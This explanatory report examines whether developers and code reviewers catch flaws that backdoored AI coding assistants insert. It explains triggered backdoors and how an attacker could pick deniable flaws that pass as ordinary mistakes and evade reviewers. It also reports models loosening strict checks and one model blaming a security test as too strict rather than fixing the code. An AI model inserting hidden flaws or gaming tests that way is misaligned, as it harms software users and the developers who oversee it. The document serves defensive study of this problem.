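Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful checking. One described examining a system's work closely at first, then stopping once it had proved reliable. Another hardly looked at what a coding agent was doing unless something wasn't working. This is sensible with an uncorrupted tool, since checking everything would take up much of the time the tool saves. But it is risky with a model that has a trigger, because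 the model can produce good work for a long time before the trigger causes it to insert malicious code.

### Do developers know that this can happen?

Alongside their laboratory experiment, Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people online and later emailed them to ask whether they knew of poisoning attacks on coding assistants. To discourage guessing, they asked people to explain what such an attack is. Of those who replied, 91.9% were unfamiliar with these attacks. The paper doesn't report how many people answered this question, though another question in the follow-up got 59 answers. Because nearly 90% of the original sample were students, the figure is good evidence that few computing students knew of these attacks in 2023, but weaker evidence about professionals.

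The survey also included a short test in which participants had to point out the vulnerable lines in two pieces of code, one with badly managed keys and one with faulty encryption. 41% succeeded on the first, 18.5% on the second, and 8.4% on both. A large share of participants did not know what such a flaw looks like. Inattention can't explain most of the failures, because participants knew there was something to find.

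Developers' stated trust was a poor guide to behavior. Only 12% of survey respondents said they trusted code from generation tools "often" or "always", compared with 51% for completion tools. In the laboratory, however, people accepted the generation tool's planted code most often. The survey and the experiment involved different people, but the contrast suggests that general skepticism about a tool does little to stop developers from accepting its code once it appears to work. Respondents who distrusted the tools nearly always gave bugs or poor suggestions as the reason, and only three people mentioned security.

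Professionals interviewed for *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) were somewhat better informed. The 27 participants had nearly 15 years of experience on average, and eight were security specialists. Some raised the possibility of a poisoned model, though they had not studied the subject, and a few said they would not be able to recognize one. Almost all said they check an assistant's code by reading it. Many said they then run it, and about half mentioned review by colleagues. Most looked for mistakes in how the code works, and only some looked specifically for security problems.

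Several of these professionals felt safe because they only asked for a few lines at a time and expected a security problem to be easy to spot in so little code. In Oh's experiment, however, most of the generation group let the four planted weaknesses through, even though each fits on a single line and the programs were short enough to write in one sitting.

By October 2026, attacks on AI models had been in the news for years, but 13 of the 21 participants Ryu and colleagues tested said they "rarely" or "never" considered an attack like the one they had just been through. Comparing this result with the 2023 survey doesn't show whether awareness has grown, because the survey asked whether people had heard of poisoning at all, and someone can know that such attacks exist without ever thinking of them while working.

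Oh and colleagues recommend training developers to check suggestions for security as well as function, which seems sensible, especially for those who couldn't find the flaw even when told to look. But their experiment didn't include a group that had been warned, so it can't show how much a warning would help. A warning may have only a modest effect, because the specialists who knew about injection still handed in injectable code. One of the people Dissanayake interviewed also skipped checks knowingly, and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

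## Can a deliberate insertion be told apart from an ordinary AI mistake?

A developer who finds a dangerous flaw in an assistant's code will fix it whatever its origin, but whether to keep using the model depends on whether someone planted the flaw. Judging that rests largely on knowing how often non-malicious models produce the same kind of flaw, which researchers have been measuring since 2021.

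### The early audits

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested GitHub's Copilot on 89 unfinished programs. Each had a gap where an obvious solution could introduce one particular type of flaw, and they asked Copilot for up to 25 ways to fill it. They checked the 1,689 resulting programs with the scanner CodeQL where they could and by hand otherwise, and found that about 40% were vulnerable.

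The flaw rate varied widely between tasks. All 21 programs that listed the contents of a folder named by the user were open to command injection, while none of the 18 programs that redirected web visitors had the flaw the researchers were looking for.

Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, studied code that people had kept. They found 733 GitHub files credited to an assistant, ran two scanners on each and checked the warnings by hand. They found at least one security weakness in 27.3% of the files (29.5% of the Python files and 24.2% of the JavaScript files). Most of the files came from small projects with few users. The models behind both audits are long obsolete.

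### Audits of current models

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The researchers removed the code that had contained each one and described what the missing code should do, without mentioning security. Six agents running frontier models then rewrote the missing code at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks. The researchers tested whether each result worked and then attacked the running program.

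The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the attacks in 25.1% of tasks. The others did so in 16.4% to 24.7%. GPT-5.6-Sol's code worked in 89% of tasks but was also secure in only 25%, so nearly two thirds of its attempts produced a working program with a security hole. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from a test of 105 C and C++ tasks, where the best pairing of agent and model wrote correct and secure code 23.8% of the time.

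These tasks are much harder than everyday programming. Each involves a security decision that a real project got wrong, and Wu and colleagues favored vulnerabilities that took large fixes in large projects. Audits of public code find far fewer problems. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) analyzed 7,703 GitHub files credited to AI tools, mostly ChatGPT, and found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of them. Much ordinary code involves no security decision, and in 39% of the files people had used the tools to write documentation.

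Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives a failure rate of 44% on a test of 80 short tasks in four programming languages, each with a gap that a model can fill securely or insecurely. The rate is almost unchanged from 45% in the company's first report. Veracode sells code scanning, so it has a commercial interest in these results. *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the company's announcement, says it tested models on their own, not agents, and didn't ask them for secure code. The best of the newly tested models, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the time.

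Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) used the company's own scanner to test whether model-written code was secure, and nobody checked the results by hand. The report justifies this by saying that the company chose four types of flaw that its scanner detects accurately. Models avoided weak cryptography in 87% of the relevant tasks and database injection in 83%. They avoided cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers, in only 15%, and log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records, in 12%.

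Wu and colleagues found a similar spread. Across the six models, 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced code that was working and secure, compared with under 1% of attempts at information-exposure tasks. A careful programmer routinely checks the size of a memory buffer, but deciding which data a program should withhold requires knowing a policy that the task description never mentions.

### Flagged code and exploitable flaws

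Whether an attacker can exploit a line that a scanner flags depends on who can reach the code and what it protects. The most common weakness in Fu and colleagues' sample was predictable random numbers, which accounted for 114 of 628 findings. Predictable numbers are dangerous in a password-reset link but usually harmless in a game, and games made up 16% of the Python files. Fu and colleagues removed false alarms by hand but didn't attack the programs. Pearce and colleagues explicitly left exploitability out of their study.

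Scanners also miss real flaws. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) define their "vulnerability rate" as the share of programs that a scanner flags. They then read 90 programs from six categories in which their two scanners had flagged nothing, and judged 24 of them vulnerable, including 14 of the 15 they checked for cross-site scripting.

A successful attack, as in Wu's tests, is much better evidence of a flaw. But a different attack might still work where one has failed, so the true rate of vulnerable code may be higher than the tests indicate.

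### What a flaw implies about the model

Bayes' rule combines how common backdoored models are with how often each kind of model writes the code in question:

P(backdoored, given the code) = p × b ÷ [p × b + (1 − p) × h]

Here p is the share of models that are backdoored, b is how often a backdoored model writes the code, and h is how often a model without a backdoor does. Nobody knows the value of p. For illustration, assume that one model in 1,000 is backdoored and that a backdoored model always writes the code its attacker chose.

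If the developer finds a weak pattern that honest models write 40% of the time (again an assumed figure), the probability that this model is backdoored rises only from 0.1% to about 0.25%. Among a million models, all 1,000 backdoored ones would write the pattern, but so would 399,600 honest ones.

Now suppose the developer finds a script tag with an unknown address, and assume that honest models write one once in 10,000 times. The same 1,000 backdoored models would write it, along with only about 100 honest ones, so the probability that the model is backdoored is now about 91%.

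The table repeats the calculation with some of Veracode's failure rates. It keeps the assumptions about backdoored models, so the last column is illustrative.

| Code found | How often honest models write it | Probability that the model is backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting flaw | 85% (Veracode) | 0.12% |
| Weak pattern in the example | 40% (assumed) | 0.25% |
| Database injection flaw | 17% (Veracode) | 0.6% |
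| Weak cryptography | 13% (Veracode) | 0.8% |
| Unknown script address | 0.01% (assumed) | 91% |

Even for the flaws that models avoid best, the probability that a flaw is a backdoor stays below 1%. Scanner errors therefore matter little here, since doubling or halving any of Veracode's rates would still leave a backdoor very unlikely. The probability would reach one half only if honest models wrote the flawed code about once in 1,000 times, which is how often backdoored models occur in this example.

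The figure for the script address is much less certain, because none of these audits measured how often honest models add one. None of the 43 types of weakness in Fu's sample covers it, but that could mean the scanners had no rule for it. The probability would fall from 91% to about 9% if either honest models added such an address once in 100 times or only one model in 100,000 were backdoored. A 9% chance of a backdoor would still justify an investigation, which a common flaw on its own would not.

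### Deniable and incriminating insertions

An attacker who wants a deliberate flaw to pass as a mistake has reason to choose one that models often introduce by accident, such as cross-site scripting, a missing permission check or code that reveals too much data. A developer who found the flaw would probably fix it, blame the model's limited ability to write secure code, and keep using the model.

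Models that aren't attempting sabotage sometimes behave in ways that would look like sabotage if they were under suspicion. When Wu's security experts read failed attempts, they found that GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced an existing program from memory, including its vulnerability, and occasionally replaced a strict check with a lenient one. Kimi-K3's own tests sometimes exposed a security problem, and the model then wrote that the test was too strict instead of fixing the code.

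Insecure code elsewhere in a project can be another innocent explanation for a vulnerability. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Agents did each task in two versions of the project, one where similar existing code was secure and one where it was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure solutions fell from 91% to 42% when the similar code was insecure, and the average drop across five models was 35 percentage points. The researchers tested for each vulnerability with an input known to trigger it, so the failures were demonstrated rather than inferred from scanner warnings.

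Questioning the model afterwards doesn't reliably show whether a flaw was deliberate either. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 70% of cases. An honest model can therefore write a flaw it is able to recognize, so recognizing it is poor evidence of a backdoor. When asked to explain the choice, the agents said in 77% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere, but a backdoored model could give the same explanation.

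However, a flaw that is already common in AI-written code gains the attacker little. If models without a backdoor leave a cross-site scripting flaw in 85% of such tasks, a backdoor can raise the rate by at most 15 percentage points. The database task in Oh's experiment had a similar limit, because most developers made the planted mistake even without an assistant. A less common flaw gains the attacker more and can still pass as an ordinary mistake. In the example, a backdoor would raise the rate of weak cryptography from 13% to 100%, but the probability of a backdoor would still be below 1% after a reviewer found the flaw.

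Asking for secure code somewhat limits the flaws an attacker can pass off as ordinary mistakes. When Wu and colleagues reran four models with one added sentence requesting it, the share of working, secure solutions rose by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of them. GPT-5.6-Sol reached 46%. The models still failed most tasks, and information exposure hardly improved, so many deliberate flaws could still pass as mistakes even if a team always asks for secure code.

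BadSeek's script tag and administrator rule would be far more incriminating because each contains a name that a particular person controls, and an investigator can look up who registered it and when. A substituted dependency also leaves a name to investigate, but a strange package name is weaker evidence because models that haven't been tampered with sometimes make up package names too.

Such a line is strong evidence that something is wrong, but the model may not be backdoored. The calculation covers only honest and backdoored models, but a developer could have pasted the line in, or an outsider could have interfered with an honest assistant, as in the attack that Ryu and colleagues tested. The 91% also applies only once somebody has noticed the address in the script tag.

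### Repeating the request

One program is weak evidence, but a team can ask the model for the same code many times. If honest models write a pattern 40% of the time and each attempt is independent, an honest model would write it ten times in a row about once in 10,000 tries. Seeing the pattern in all ten attempts would raise the probability of a backdoor to just over 90% under the earlier assumptions, about as much as finding a single unknown script address would.

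This is too optimistic, because the rate of about 40% that Pearce found for Copilot was an average over tasks, and on some tasks Copilot produced the flaw every time. If a model produces a flaw on every run, the team may only have found a task that the model always gets wrong.

Comparing the suspect model with another one helps, but models without backdoors also differ from each other. In Wu's tests, all six models solved 19 tasks securely, none solved another 252 securely, and only some solved the remaining 179 securely. If a suspect model fails a task that another model solves, that is therefore weak evidence of a deliberate insertion. A clean copy of the same model would be a much better comparison, but the team may not be able to get one if the publisher planted the backdoor.

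The team can also keep the task fixed, change one detail that might be the trigger, and compare the code the model writes. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran used this method to test whether the industry a program was for affected its security. They replaced general terms in their requests with terms from eight industries and repeated each request five times. Scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs from the neutral requests and 13.2% of those from the reworded ones. The rate was 11.4% for fuller industry requests, but those also changed parts of the task, which made the comparison less reliable. None of the eight industries had a detectable effect.

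These tests work only if the trigger is present. With AISLE's models, repeating tasks from outside the Linux kernel would have revealed nothing. A team investigating a real incident would do best to replay the original session with the same files, instructions and date. This requires a saved record of the session, because a shortened version of the request might leave out the trigger.

The full replay also includes any insecure code nearby that an honest model might have copied. Running other models on the same files would help to check for copying, as would repairing the nearby code and trying again. If the flaw persists after the repair, the team can change the project's name, the customer or the date and see whether the model stops writing it.

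A modest shift in how often a model writes insecure code, like the one CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1, may well be an accident of training. A jump from never to always, as in AISLE's models, would be hard to explain as an accident, although an attacker could make the jump smaller by training the backdoor to act only some of the time.

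## How often do human reviewers find a flaw in a change?

If a developer accepts a flaw that a coding model inserted, the next person who could find it is the colleague who reviews the pull request. Researchers have measured how often reviewers find flaws by planting known ones in code and counting how many people report them.

In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 web developers to review a small web application for security. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types: database injection, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so the best reviewers may have found more partly because they were more willing to report a possible flaw.

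These developers knew that their job was to find vulnerabilities. Most reviewers just get a request to look over a change.

### A familiar flaw and a less familiar one

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested the more ordinary kind of review in an online experiment with 146 people. Nearly two thirds of them reviewed code daily, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. They read about 140 lines of Java that managed employees' vacations. The researchers told participants that they wanted to improve code review and did not mention security.

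Each participant received one of two versions at random. In one, the program was open to database injection through an employee's ID. In the other, it accepted a number without checking the range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative value. Both flaws occur because the program fails to check its input. But injection is a textbook attack that many programmers recognize on sight, while a reviewer who sees an unchecked number has to work out how an attacker could exploit it.

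After the first review, the researchers told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was or where it was. Those who had missed it could then look again.

| Result | Database injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 of 80 (16%) | 7 of 66 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 of 80 (19%) | 45 of 66 (68%) |

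The paper's text gives 18% as the share of reviewers who found the unchecked number in the first review, but its own counts come to 21%. It also describes developers as seven times more likely to find the injection flaw, but seven is the ratio of the odds, where the odds are the number of people who found a flaw divided by the number who missed it. Those odds were 52 to 28 for the injection flaw and 14 to 52 for the unchecked number. The share of reviewers who found the injection flaw was about three times the share who found the unchecked number.

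The warning helped much more with the injection, the familiar flaw, because a warning can only remind people of attacks they already know about. Of the people who had missed the injection at first, 46% found it after the warning, compared with 13% of those who had missed the unchecked number. Most of those who found the injection the second time said they had needed a reminder to think about security.

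The experiment had no group that reviewed the code again without a warning, so some of the improvement could have come from the second reading. Rereading alone may have done little, though. The code also contained an ordinary planted bug, which 76 of the 146 participants found in the first review, and none of the others reported it in the second. This is weak evidence, because by then they were looking for a vulnerability.

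Eight of the people who never found the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability mentioned in the warning. Across the whole sample, though, finding the bug had no measurable relationship with finding the vulnerability.

Years of professional experience made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for other factors. People did better if they reviewed code more often, or if they said they considered vulnerabilities when writing their own code. The finding about experience fits the 2013 result and the experiment by Oh and colleagues, in which experience did not protect developers from a poisoned assistant.

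The detection rates could be too high for everyday work because the researchers excluded people who skipped or skimmed the review, which a real team doesn't do. They could also be too low, since a reviewer at work usually knows the project and has to deal with the consequences of a mistake.

### What an instruction to look for security problems does

Telling reviewers what to look for should help if they miss flaws partly because they are thinking about something else. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested this by having 150 participants review 160 lines of Java for registering users of a website. The change had two vulnerabilities. The program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

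The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first received no security instruction. The second was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The third and fourth received the same instruction as the second, plus a checklist. The third group's checklist was a general one with 22 items, and the fourth group's had seven items chosen for this change. Both checklists included items that pointed to the two flaws.

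| Condition | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Instruction only | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The paper prints the last figure as 61%, which appears to be a slip, since 28 of 41 is 68%.

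The abstract of *Less is More* states that the instruction makes detection eight times as probable. This can't be right as a statement about probability. Counting both flaws together, people without an instruction found 8 of a possible 66, or 12%, and eight times that would be 97%. People with only the instruction found 44 of a possible 82, or 54%. The figure of eight is again a ratio of odds:

odds with the instruction = 44 ÷ 38 ≈ 1.16

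odds without it = 8 ÷ 58 ≈ 0.14

odds ratio ≈ 8.4

Recall rose about 4.4-fold. That is still a very large effect for a few sentences of instruction, but the instructed reviewers missed 46% of the flaws. The effect also differed greatly between the two flaws. Detection of the outdated method roughly tripled, while detection of the logged password rose from one person in 33 to nearly half.

Of the 33 reviewers who were not told to look for security problems, eight found one flaw and none found both. Among the 117 people in the other three groups, who were told to look, 43 found both flaws and 41 found one. The remaining 33, more than a quarter, found neither and would have let both vulnerabilities through.

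Neither checklist produced a significant improvement over the instruction alone. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but it showed no sign of one for the logged password, which 46% of each group found. Some participants ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. Others read the relevant item but didn't know enough to apply it, including one who had thought MD5 was a good choice.

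The only uninstructed reviewer who found the logged password worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. Nine of the others said they had focused on things other than security, such as the code's structure and readability. Lack of knowledge was the most common explanation for missing the outdated method, with ten mentions. Three people said that finding such a flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed that someone else would do a separate security assessment.

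Calling in more reviewers is another option. If each one finds a flaw with probability r, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n reviewers finds it is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If reviewers find flaws independently of one another, at least one of three uninstructed reviewers, each with 12% recall, would find a given flaw about 32% of the time. With instructed reviewers, whose recall is 54%, the figure would be 79% for two and about 90% for three. These estimates are optimistic because colleagues often share the same training and habits. If everyone in a team believes that checking cryptography is somebody else's job, a third reviewer adds little.

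The instruction may also work less well in daily use than in the experiment, where participants read it immediately before a single short review. A developer who sees the same sentence above every pull request may soon stop noticing it, especially if the team has more changes to review than before. The researchers counted the vulnerabilities that people found but not their false alarms, so it isn't known how many harmless lines the instructed reviewers would have flagged. The 2013 result suggests that reviewers who find more real vulnerabilities could also raise more false alarms.

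### What reviewers usually look for

Ordinary review may be closer to the first row of that table or to the second, depending on whether reviewers think about security without being told to. For *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed ten professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners. Only nine of the 182 mentioned security when asked an open question about the issues people focus on in review. Later in the survey, after the questions had turned to security, 111 said they always consider it.

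Both answers could be partly true. Someone who lists readability and correctness first may still notice an obvious vulnerability, and an open question captures only what comes to mind. But the experiments suggest that the first answer better predicts behavior, since most uninstructed reviewers missed flaws that they could often find when told to look for them.

The pattern also includes people who work on important software. Of the respondents, 105 said they develop security-sensitive systems, and 126 said their company or project expects developers to ensure security. But two thirds reported that their company provides no security training, and 122 said they get no recognition for reviewing code securely. Respondents named lack of training and knowledge as a difficulty more often than any other. Eight also mentioned third-party libraries, because the library's code is often absent from the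 code they maintain, so they can't check it during a review.

Real code reviews also contain little discussion of security. Earlier work cited by Braz and colleagues (2021) found that only about 1% of review comments in the Chromium browser project concerned potential security flaws. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) covers 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects, identifies 413 vulnerable changes (roughly one in 650), and concludes that review can identify common types of vulnerability. Neither figure measures the share of vulnerable changes that reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many they missed. Security comments may be rare because there was little to find or because reviewers rarely looked.

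The reviewer's usual goal matters more for catching a malicious insertion than the average recall in any of these experiments. Reviewers mostly want to know whether a change does its job and whether the team will be able to maintain it. If a backdoored model solves the task well, as AISLE's models did, its change does well on both counts. Only a reviewer who also asked what else the change did would have a reason to look closely at an extra line.

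An attacker can also choose a flaw that reviewers tend to miss, in which case an average detection rate over several flaws overstates the protection. Uninstructed reviewers found the database injection 65% of the time and the logged password 3% of the time, in changes of similar length in the same language. The two figures come from different experiments with different participants, but the samples alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

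The instruction that worked in the 2022 experiment was about vulnerabilities, and a script tag like BadSeek's may not count as one. A reviewer looking for weak cryptography and unchecked input might still question an unfamiliar web address, but these experiments didn't include one. Covering that case would probably mean asking reviewers to account for every part of the change that the task did not require, which nobody in these studies tried.

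### When reviewers know that a model wrote the code

Reviewers might be more careful with a change if they knew that an assistant had written it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations as they reviewed four short Python files. Some passages were labeled as generated by a language model and shown with the request that had supposedly produced them. In fact, people had written all the code, and the same passages appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so any difference in behavior came from the label.

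Participants looked at labeled code for longer. On one six-line passage, the label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15. On a more complex 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. The label made almost no difference for very short or simple code.

The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps usually mean that someone is reading line by line, and long ones that they are skipping ahead. The label had no detectable effect on jump length, although participants spent more time on the AI-written code and many said in interviews that they had read it more thoroughly.

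The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many people found them, so it is unknown whether the extra seconds would help people find a flaw. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, people who took longer were more likely to find the logged password, but not significantly more likely to find the outdated method. Careful reviewers may simply take longer, so this doesn't prove that slowing down would help.

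The label also changed what some people looked for. Twenty of the 32 said they applied the same criteria to all the code, while the other 12 adjusted theirs to the mistakes they expected from a model. Those who trusted AI more focused on style and consistency, and those who trusted it less checked the logic. A label can also draw attention away from code. One test manager, who expected fewer logical errors from a model than from a person, said they paid little attention to the labeled code unless they had time left over.

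Fourteen participants used the request printed in the label. Half of them treated it at least partly as a specification, and the researchers saw their eyes move back and forth between the request and the code. This habit could help reviewers catch an insertion, because a script tag or an administrator rule that nobody requested has no counterpart in the request. But a reviewer who only confirms that each requested feature is present can still miss an extra one, so the habit helps only if they also check that each part of the code was requested.

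A label that only identifies code as written by a model is much less alarming than a warning about sabotage. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) gave 14 machine-learning practitioners files that included two backdoored programs. Nobody raised a security concern before being warned, and one person found one of the two backdoors afterwards.

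### The flawed patches sent to the Linux kernel

Reviewers did well in the best-known test of review against deliberate flaws, which took place in a real project. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send patches (proposed changes) to the Linux kernel's developers. Some of the patches were deliberately flawed, and the reviewers didn't know they were being studied. LWN, a news site about Linux development, says the resulting paper's purpose was essentially to show that this could be done.

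After the study caused an outcry in April 2021, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, whose members include senior kernel developers, investigated what had happened to each patch. Kangjie Lu, one of the researchers, quoted the board's full report in a public reply (Lu (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*). It covers five patches:

- Three were deliberately flawed, and reviewers recognized all three as incorrect. Two received a first reply within hours, and the third waited six days.
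- One was meant to be flawed but was in fact valid, because its author had misunderstood how part of the kernel works. A maintainer, the developer responsible for that part, accepted it.
- One was, according to the researchers, an honest fix from a separate project that went out under a false name by accident. The maintainer ignored it because kernel developers already knew that the name was false.

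The board concluded that reviewers had caught or ignored every invalid patch and that the review process had worked as intended. The researchers' paper, however, presented the accepted patch as incorrect. The board wrote that it was unclear why the paper did so, since the maintainer had confirmed to the author that the change was acceptable. The university withdrew the paper that April.

The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) accepts the board's account and agrees that one of the study's four patches was valid, but it also claims that reviewers stopped all four at the review stage. According to the board, the valid patch entered the kernel's code repository, and the developers later asked for its removal because the kernel project does not accept contributions under false names. In both accounts,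 no deliberate flaw from the study passed review.

Catching all three patches is encouraging, but three is a very small sample. If kernel reviewers caught only half of such patches, they would still catch three in a row one time in eight. The board was also judging a process its own members help to run, but the university confirmed the findings and had little reason to flatter the reviewers.

The reviewers who caught the patches treated at least two of the three as honest mistakes and suggested corrections. One maintainer took the sender for a beginner and tried to teach them. These reviewers didn't need to suspect an attack to catch the flaw, because they knew their part of the kernel well enough to see that the patch was wrong. A maintainer with years of experience in one piece of code has a big advantage over a stranger who reads 140 lines in an online experiment.

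Such knowledge would also give a maintainer a good chance of noticing a line that doesn't belong in the function, like the one AISLE's models added. But the maintainer would have to object to an unnecessary line in a working patch, and the Minnesota study didn't test how often maintainers do that.

The investigation also found ordinary mistakes that reviewers had missed. Kernel developers rechecked 435 earlier changes connected with the university's researchers, all of which had already passed review. The university says it had submitted its patches from before the study in good faith. The developers judged 349 of the changes correct but found 39 incorrect ones that still needed fixing. Others had already corrected another 25, so roughly one accepted change in seven had been faulty.

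"Incorrect" covers any kind of mistake, and an attacker probably couldn't have used most of them. The total also leaves out the patches that reviewers rejected in those years, so it can't be used to calculate what share of incorrect patches they caught. But these were real changes in a project with expert reviewers, and dozens of faults stayed in the code until the developers had a reason to distrust the people who had submitted the changes.

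## What happens to review when AI writes most of the code and also reviews it?

In the experiments by Braz and colleagues, each participant read one change of about 150 lines. A reviewer on a team that uses coding agents has a queue of changes to review, and another AI system may already have commented on them.

### More code to review

In 2026 LeadDev, a publisher for software engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and 325 completed the survey. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger.

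Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones. Most said developers still read the code, with 82% reporting that most or all of it is manually reviewed before merging. But 58% said they understand the intent and not every detail, and 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Someone who reads for intent could easily approve a page like BadSeek's, which does everything the developer asked for.

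CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if managers believe their reviewers are overloaded. The survey answers are also opinions. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by two Harvard economists, Chen and Stratton (2026), instead uses records of actual work from Jellyfish, whose software shows companies what their engineering teams are doing. The records combine GitHub activity with task lists, calendars and data on the use of AI tools. The November 2026 version of the paper, which Woodruff (2026) summarizes in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026.

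Firms adopted coding agents at different times, and the economists used these differences to estimate what the agents changed:

estimated effect = change at firms that adopted − change over the same period at firms that had not

The subtraction removes trends that affect every firm, but it gives the right answer only if, without the agents, the adopters would have changed in the same way as the other firms. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because a firm's adoption date depends heavily on how long its security checks, legal approval and trials take. A firm that reorganized its teams just as it bought the agents would still distort the estimate.

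| Measure | Estimated change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labor spent on review | +43.4% |
| Labor spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% (borderline) |

The review times probably include waiting for the author to respond, so the labor estimate is a better guide to how closely people read. Review labor rose by about as much as the number of lines, which suggests that reviewers spent roughly the same effort on each line as before. The comparison is rough because each figure has a margin of error, but it doesn't fit the common complaint that reviewers now approve everything unread. Woodruff had made that complaint days earlier and withdrew it after reading the paper.

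As Woodruff notes, firms that pay for this kind of analysis may be more disciplined than others. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly either, but that is not evidence about malicious code, because users report software that fails and a well-made insertion leaves the software working.

Firms can't easily add reviewers. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, and that knowledge takes time to build. Knowing the code also helped the kernel's maintainers catch the Minnesota patches.

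Faster review is worth a lot of money. Chen and Stratton's model projects that software output would rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also finds that human bottlenecks limit the gains from AI, though it doesn't single out review. Some companies set targets for the number of approved changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one that has been committed since mid-2025 to doubling merged pull requests per engineer.

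A firm can shorten approval times by making changes smaller and easier to understand, or by approving more of them without a person reading them. Woodruff points out that the two look the same on a chart of approval times.

Another option is to accept fewer changes. The open-source developer Armin Ronacher gives the example of Pi, a project that automatically closes pull requests unless they come from trusted people. This saves reviewers' time, but a trusted person can use a backdoored assistant without knowing it.

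### The size of a change and the time per line

Flaws are plausibly harder to find in larger changes. A reviewer with an hour for 200 lines can spend 18 seconds on each line, but only 9 if the change doubles in length. An engineer at Google Cloud describes a pull request so big that no single reviewer could understand it. When the team tried to split it up, some parts were approved while related parts were still waiting for a reviewer.

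Precise figures for how the size of a change affects review circulate widely but are poorly supported. According to Knaisoma's blog post *code review bottleneck*, reviewers catch defects in 87% of changes under 100 lines, 78% of those with 100 to 300 lines and 28% of those above 1,000. The post also claims that review works best at 200 to 400 lines, but its own figures are highest for the smallest changes. Such rates also seem hard to measure on ordinary changes, because nobody knows how many defects the reviewers missed.

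The experiments by Braz and colleagues don't support a single detection rate for short changes, because detection depended heavily on the kind of flaw. They also didn't vary the length of the change, so they can't show how much worse the same people would have done with 1,000 lines.

Observational studies support a weaker claim, that the size of a change is associated with the quality of its review and how long the review takes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research that found this association. It may not be due to size alone, because large changes also tend to be more complicated and may go to different reviewers.

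Even less is known about whether spending more time on each line helps reviewers find flaws. Neither the eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues nor the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues showed that it does. More time can't help much with a one-line insertion if the reviewer reads the line and sees nothing odd.

### How well AI reviewers find flaws

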